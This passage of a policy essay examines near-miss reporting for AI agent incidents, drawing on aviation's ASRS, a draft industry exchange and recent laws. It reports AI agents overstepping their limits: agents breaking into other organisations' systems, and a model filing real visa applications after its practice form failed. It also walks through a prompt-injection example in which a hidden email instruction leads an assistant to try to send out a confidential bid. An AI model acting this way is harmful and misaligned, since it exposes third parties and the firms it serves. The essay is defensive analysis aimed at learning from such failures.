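Evidence from real projects supports this. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014), Madsen's study of two decades of uncrewed NASA flights found that staff were more likely to report near-misses when the agency put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the importance of the project. Other things also changed at NASA over those 20 years, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments. Telling staff that safety comes first may also have little effect if the organisation promotes managers who skip reviews and happen to avoid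 an incident.

Asking reviewers to judge before they learn the outcome would address outcome bias more directly. The investigator could stop the timeline at 09:12, just before the assistant tries to send the bid, and ask a colleague how likely harm is and whether the decision to exempt replies from approval was sound. The colleague would write down the answers before learning about the size limit. This remedy is an inference from Baron and Hershey's experiments, which did not test it, but it withholds the information that caused the bias.

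Getting someone to judge a decision without knowing its outcome is hard in a small company, where everyone soon hears the story. Even a colleague who hasn't heard it will guess that something happened because they are being asked about the decision. Including a few ordinary decisions that led to no event would make this guess less reliable.

When everyone already knows the outcome, reviewers can rate the decision twice, once as it happened and once imagining that the bid had reached a competitor. If the two ratings differ, the reviewers should explain what the decision-maker could have known that would justify the difference. Baron and Hershey's students gave equal ratings to 46 per cent of the matched pairs when they saw both outcomes. Some of those equal ratings came only from memory, so they don't prove sound judgement, but the exercise at least exposes inconsistency.

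Firms can also help reduce the bias by setting review triggers in advance, so that the decision to review an event isn't left to people who are relieved that nothing happened. The triggers should be facts that the firm can establish without knowing the outcome. The Amazon Q attack would have met the trigger "unapproved code reached a release" but not "a customer lost data". A fixed list can't anticipate new kinds of attack, however, and staff under pressure may describe an event so that it just misses a trigger. The firm therefore needs some discretion to add events, but should require a written reason from anyone who wants to leave out an event that meets a trigger.

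A firm can hold managers accountable, as Dillon and Tinsley urge, and still run the blameless reviews that Google recommends. To do both, it can make managers answer for how they made a decision, including which checks they skipped and why, without punishing honest mistakes. It has to apply the same standard after a success, a near-miss and a failure.

### Overreacting to vivid events

Making a near-miss feel dangerous can work too well, because a frightening story attracts money and attention that a duller risk may need more.

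Suppose a firm's agent almost publishes a master password. The firm estimates that this could happen once in five years, with an even chance of a theft that costs £200,000, so the expected loss is £20,000 a year. Hidden instructions also reach the email assistant about 50 times a year, and one in 100 leads to a theft of the same size. The expected loss from these is £100,000 a year, although no single message would alarm anyone. Even rough estimates like these can stop a firm from spending its whole budget on the password.

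A hurried repair can also weaken a good safeguard. After the attack on its email assistant, the manufacturer might require the sales manager to approve every action the assistant takes, including opening a file. If she then gets 200 requests a day, she will soon approve them without reading. Requiring approval only when the assistant sends an attachment outside the company would give her far fewer requests and a better chance of noticing a harmful one.

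## Reporting near-misses and sharing the lessons

A hidden instruction that works against one company's email assistant may also work against other companies' assistants built on the same model. The company that had the near-miss can fix its own systems, but the others stay exposed unless someone warns them. Aviation has had a system for collecting and sharing such warnings since 1976, and the main proposals for AI borrow from it.

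### How aviation collects close calls

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

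The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then set up a scheme for reporting such events. It soon concluded that people would speak more freely to an agency that couldn't punish them. In 1976 the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports, and the scheme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report anything they consider unsafe, including their own mistakes. The reporter describes what happened and writes their name and contact details on a separate identification strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then return the strip without keeping a copy, and remove names, exact dates and other identifying details before the account goes into a database.

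The returned strip also serves as a receipt. If the FAA later finds that the reporter accidentally broke a rule, it records the violation but waives the fine or suspension, provided the receipt shows that the report was submitted within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), an issue of a software vendor's newsletter, argues that each of these features removes a particular reason for staying silent. According to the newsletter, the program has received more than a million reports without a breach of any reporter's identity.

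If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, though it can't order anyone to make changes. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of anonymous accounts and lets anyone search the database. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is.

### Carrying the idea over to computer security

Bair and colleagues proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System along these lines in 2018. They thought fear of lawsuits and regulatory penalties was a major obstacle to learning from security failures, and that a modest effort by policymakers could do a lot to remove it.

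The idea was still a proposal in spring 2021, when Harvard's Belfer Center held a workshop for more than 70 experts. Its main subject was a computer-security version of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes in the United States, but the head of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) also took part in one session. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) reports that ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and explains why near-misses should be easier to share than breaches.

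One proposal for sharing near-misses defines them as situations in which at least one control failed but no bad outcome followed. Its argument rests on the cases in which another control then worked. That success makes a lawsuit less likely, so the company's lawyers worry less, and it gives the company a flattering story to tell. The attacker may already know that the victim noticed, so publication reveals less. Mixing near-misses with successful attacks in one collection also makes the victims harder to identify.

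Knake and colleagues give an example of a company that treated a near-miss as a success. In 2020, the security firm Palo Alto Networks blocked an intrusion and traced it to a server running software from SolarWinds. Attackers had planted malicious code in that software, which thousands of organisations used. The firm later published an account of its success, but it hadn't investigated how the code got onto the server. According to Knake and colleagues, a deeper investigation or wider sharing of the near-miss might have exposed the whole campaign sooner.

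The argument is weakest for attacks that failed by luck, because no control worked and the company has no success to advertise. The manufacturer whose assistant tried to send a confidential bid outside the company would have to admit that its filter missed the malicious message, the model obeyed it, and only a file size limit stopped the theft. Few companies would publish that under their own name, so a confidential channel matters more for these events than for attacks that a safeguard stopped.

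Anyone copying ASRS would also have to decide who can report. A pilot can write to NASA without asking the airline, but an employee of the manufacturer who sent the assistant's transcript to an outside body might be breaking a confidentiality agreement. If only the company can report, its lawyers and press office will read the report first, and it may lose the candour that makes the aviation accounts useful.

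### The draft Shared AI Findings Exchange

The most developed plan for AI is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology companies that Nvidia announced after the attack on Hugging Face, published a draft of it on 4 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

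According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report cases where an AI system gets into another organisation's systems without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so. They would also report certain near-misses. The draft says that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and that an agent's belief that it was in a simulation is no excuse for not reporting. This rules out the defence that Anthropic's first account of its test incidents might have suggested.

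The triggers depend on what the agent did, regardless of who told it to. On that reading, SAFE could cover a prompt injection that sends an agent into somebody else's system, a case the US practices of October 2026 leave out. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects near-misses to be the most valuable reports. He points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (2026) that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes cases where an agent probes a boundary and fails.

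The draft sets five deadlines, which Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* between them describe.

| Deadline | What the member does |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Tells customers about a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary factual report, where security, the law and the investigation allow |
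| 90 days | Reports on repairs |

Members would also keep the prompts, any human approvals, and records of the agent's actions, tool calls and permissions. SAFE would look for failures that recur across members and recommend shared controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) adds that SAFE could publish tests and detection rules for other organisations to run. A second company could then quickly try the email with the hidden order on its own assistant.

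The draft calls for independent governance, with no single vendor in control of the findings, and would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". But it names no outside body to hold the reports the way NASA does for aviation. TinyFish understands that reports would go to the alliance itself. If so, a company would send an account of its failures to a body that includes its competitors.

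SAFE also offers no legal protection. Under the draft, as quoted by TinyFish, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A court could therefore order a company to give someone suing it the same detailed record it had preserved to help others learn.

SAFE is less like aviation's reporting systems than its backers suggest. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a system for analysing flight accidents, although its protections don't cover accidents. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the software around an agent is like a flight recorder, which experts can examine after an accident. But flight recorders are used in crash investigations, where the NTSB can compel evidence and publishes the airline's name, while ASRS relies on voluntary reports. In its draft, SAFE asks for evidence on the scale of a crash investigation, but it can't compel that evidence as the NTSB can,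 and it doesn't offer the protection that leads pilots to report to ASRS.

In September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments, and the alliance, which the Linux Foundation now runs, does not appear to have adopted it since. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not members in October, so the two laboratories whose agents prompted the proposal would have no duty under it. When asked whether rivals would share information, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford conceded that some would wonder whether it was good for them. He pointed to the hundreds of companies waiting to join, but their interest in membership does not yet show that they are willing to report.

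### What the law requires

In the European Union, an organisation under the NIS2 Directive must report a significant incident with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The duty doesn't depend on actual damage, so a publisher that shipped malicious code capable of severe disruption could have to report it even if the code failed to run.

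Article 30 of the directive lets any organisation voluntarily report near-misses to the national authorities, even if the directive doesn't otherwise apply to it. A voluntary report can't create additional obligations for the organisation, but the authorities may deal with compulsory reports first.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require companies to report near-misses. It counts an event as a serious incident only if it leads to a result such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code sets reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but includes near-misses only as supporting data, when they form a pattern that may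 be connected with a serious incident.

California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they lead to death or injury. The only listed event that counts without causing harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, and it doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

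The attack on Hugging Face showed how high this threshold is. California officials said the attack did not qualify, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the EU, whose rules don't require an independent investigation. If about 700 agents can break into another company without triggering California's duty to report, a failed attempt is very unlikely to trigger it.

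New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to report several kinds of harmless event, including a critical failure of technical controls, if they showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the Act much closer to California's law, although developers will have only 72 hours to report.

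The state laws apply to companies that develop frontier models, and would not cover the manufacturer with the email assistant. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's rules by calling for independent reporting that goes further. By early 2026, they write, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments. Openly available models add to the problem because people can run them on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what happens and so has nothing to report.

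There are good reasons not to require companies to report every near-miss. A regulator can often discover that a company hid a breach, because the victims complain or the stolen data turns up for sale. A concealed near-miss usually leaves no trace outside the company, so mostly honest companies would comply with a duty to report it. The nuclear regulator avoids this problem by keeping inspectors at every plant, but no AI regulator does this at the firms that use agents.

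### Voluntary reports to the US government

The last three of the ten practices in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deal with reporting. An operator should tell everyone whose systems its agent compromised, including the owners of systems it only passed through to reach its target. The National Law Review adds that the operator should share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own investigators, and pass the lessons on to the companies that supplied the model, the tests and the infrastructure.

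After meeting any legal duties, the operator should voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the National Security Agency. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why. This focus is sensible because an ordinary cybersecurity report would describe the damaged systems but might leave out the agent's behaviour, which is the part another laboratory could learn from. The tenth practice covers sharing information with the public.

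The White House wants faster and firmer reporting. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

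The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process, which could cover near-misses or ignore them. The visa applications are a good argument for covering near-misses, because the applications did no apparent damage but showed that a model would use the real system when a test was broken.

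### What companies disclose

Manifold Security, which sells security products for AI, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 cases by 30 October 2026, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures gave the root cause in full, and 12 per cent gave the exact model and version.

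Manifold has a commercial interest in showing that companies disclose too little, and its staff decided what counts as a full explanation. Still, the figures for models and versions should be fairly easy to check. They also matter for near-misses, because another company can't tell whether a failed attack would work on its own assistant without knowing which model the attacker targeted.

The 70 days include the time before anyone noticed an incident, so they measure more than reluctance to disclose. Anthropic could not have disclosed its January incident before finding it in August. Poor monitoring and a secretive legal department could cause the same delay, but they need different remedies. The ledger should list the discovery and disclosure dates separately wherever they are known.

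In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and reached files that were not public. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI identified the breach in August, while reviewing old records, and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox. OpenAI's Chris Lehane accepted that the company should have been much faster. He said it now contacts an affected organisation as soon as it is confident that something happened, but he did not commit to a deadline.

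Lehane also pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis and others want to know immediately. A company can satisfy both by sending a short notice first and a fuller report later, as NIS2 requires and SAFE proposes. The company must be able to correct the first notice later. If AWS had been able to report to a confidential channel on the day it removed the malicious code from Amazon Q, it could have done so without claiming to know whether the code had run.

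Nobody has a comparable record of near-misses, and the 59 cases can't provide one because they include only harmful events that became public. Near-misses are almost certainly disclosed less often than harmful events, because there is no victim to force the company to disclose them, and outsiders who might have reported them usually don't know they happened.

### Choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that shape a reporting system. These are its purpose, who sends and receives reports, which kinds of event it covers, whether harm must have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report is made. Several of these choices explain why ASRS, SAFE and California's law would treat the same near-miss so differently.

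| Choice | ASRS | SAFE draft | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals in aviation | Member organisations | Frontier developers, and the public if they wish |
| Who receives reports | NASA, not the regulator | The exchange | A state emergency office |
| Is reporting compulsory? | No | For members, but joining is voluntary | For developers |
| Are harmless events included? | Yes | Certain near-misses | One narrow kind |
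| Is the reporter anonymous? | Yes, after analysts have read the report | In shared findings, as an aim | Not to the state |
| Is there relief from penalties? | Yes, for most accidental violations | No | No |

A voluntary system has to give people a reason to report, and ASRS does so with anonymity and the waiver. A compulsory system needs a threshold clear enough for a company to know when it has broken the law, which favours events with visible harm. A single channel for both may have the drawbacks of each, because a company will hesitate to volunteer a near-miss to the office that could fine it for a late incident report.

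A reasonable arrangement would require companies to report serious incidents to a regulator and let them report near-misses voluntarily to a separate body. But companies often don't know at first which kind of event they have had. Knake and colleagues observe that some apparent near-misses turn out to be incidents, and vice versa. They suggest a single desk that takes every notification and passes it to the right place. For this to work, a company should get credit for reporting on time even if it chose the wrong category, and the desk should tell the company before passing a confidential report to a regulator.

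Companies also need to describe events in the same way. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop asked for common report formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. If one company calls the email attack a blocked message and another calls it a failed theft, whoever receives both reports may not notice that they describe the same weakness.

### Liability

A near-miss usually leaves nobody with a loss to sue over, but a written record of it can hurt the company in a later lawsuit. Suppose the manufacturer writes a frank report about its filter, postpones the repair, and loses a customer's drawings to the same trick six months later. The customer's lawyer would use the report to show that the manufacturer knew about the danger, so a cautious legal department may prefer that nobody write one.

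Confidentiality gives those who report near-misses some protection, but less than in aviation. A great many pilots could have filed a given report of a missed altitude, but only one laboratory could have filed an account of hundreds of AI agents attacking another company in July 2026, even with the names removed. Anonymity would work better for ordinary firms that deploy agents, because there are many of them and their near-misses will often look alike.

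Legislators could instead protect the report but not the underlying facts. Aviation comes close to this, since the FAA can't use an ASRS report to punish the person who filed it but can still act on radar data. A customer who had lost drawings could then demand the manufacturer's logs, but not the candid analysis the manufacturer sent to the exchange. The protection could lapse if the company didn't fix the weakness within a set time, so that it couldn't gain immunity just by reporting.

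At the workshop, lawyers mostly talked about blame and engineers about learning, and no one proposed a system that does both. Knake and colleagues also concluded that companies are unlikely to cooperate fully with voluntary incident investigations. Nvidia's Julien Soriano is more hopeful about SAFE. He told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but Nvidia is one of the proposal's sponsors, and no company had filed a report when he spoke.

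Staying silent about a near-miss also carries legal risk. The National Law Review expects the October practices, though voluntary, to become the standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably. It also advises companies to put investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that they can claim legal privilege. Privilege may keep a report out of court, but it also gives the company a reason not to share it with others.

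### Help to attackers

Publishing the reason an attack failed could help the next attacker succeed. If the manufacturer disclosed that its mail server had rejected a 31-megabyte file, the next attacker would ask for a smaller one. This risk is especially serious when the protection was accidental, because the attacker needs to correct only one mistake.

Developers of ordinary software usually fix a flaw before disclosing it. Krell warns that this often won't work for agents. He says in Infosecurity Magazine that when a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to assign a number to. The company can still block the attack in its own systems, for example by requiring approval for attachments, but the model will remain vulnerable wherever else people use it.

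Knake and colleagues answer part of the objection by noting that many attackers rely on published flaws that already have patches, so they may learn little from a report. Investigators should also consider what an attacker would find out anyway. If a company's internal network has no barriers between its machines, an intruder will discover that within minutes, so leaving it out of the report withholds it only from defenders.

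Different readers can also get different versions of the report. Members of an exchange might receive the hostile message so that they can test their assistants, while the public version explains that the filter missed hidden text and the approval rule ignored replies. But an exchange with hundreds of members will probably leak the message eventually, so it should assume that restricting access only gives people more time to make repairs.

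### Too many reports, and reports that change nothing

AI has made it easy to write a convincing report of a problem that doesn't exist. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how AI-generated reports of software flaws have overwhelmed the people who check them. It names two programmes that closed because of the volume, one for cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, and the other the Internet Bug Bounty on the HackerOne platform. A near-miss exchange that accepted every quarantined message would be overwhelmed in the same way.

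The comparison isn't exact, because bug bounties pay for reports, which encourages people to send in doubtful ones. ASRS doesn't pay for reports, but it handles 100,000 a year, or about 400 each working day. If a first reading took 15 minutes, reading them all would take 100 hours a day, or about 13 full-time analysts. An AI exchange with a similar load could give every report a first reading, but it couldn't fully investigate or replay each attack.

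The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, argues that reporting rules need clear definitions and that not every incident should qualify. Its members have an interest in narrow rules, since broader ones would burden them, but the point also holds for near-misses. An exchange could ask for a full report only when an attack got past a barrier that should have stopped it, and ask for monthly counts of the rest. The counts would still help it notice when many companies' filters began to miss the same kind of message.

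Collecting reports and doing nothing with them would be a worse failing. OpenAI's staff saw agents on the internet weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but that information didn't lead to a response. An outside exchange could repeat this failure on a larger scale. SAFE's reusable tests would help because a company can act on them without anyone's permission, but only the developer can retrain a model that keeps obeying hidden text.

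The National Transportation Safety Board can't order the Department of Transportation to accept its recommendations, but the law requires the department to reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses. An AI exchange could require the same of developers in its membership agreement. If a developer learned that the same hidden instruction had worked on its model at five companies, it would have to state in writing what it planned to do, and the companies could decide whether to keep renting the model.
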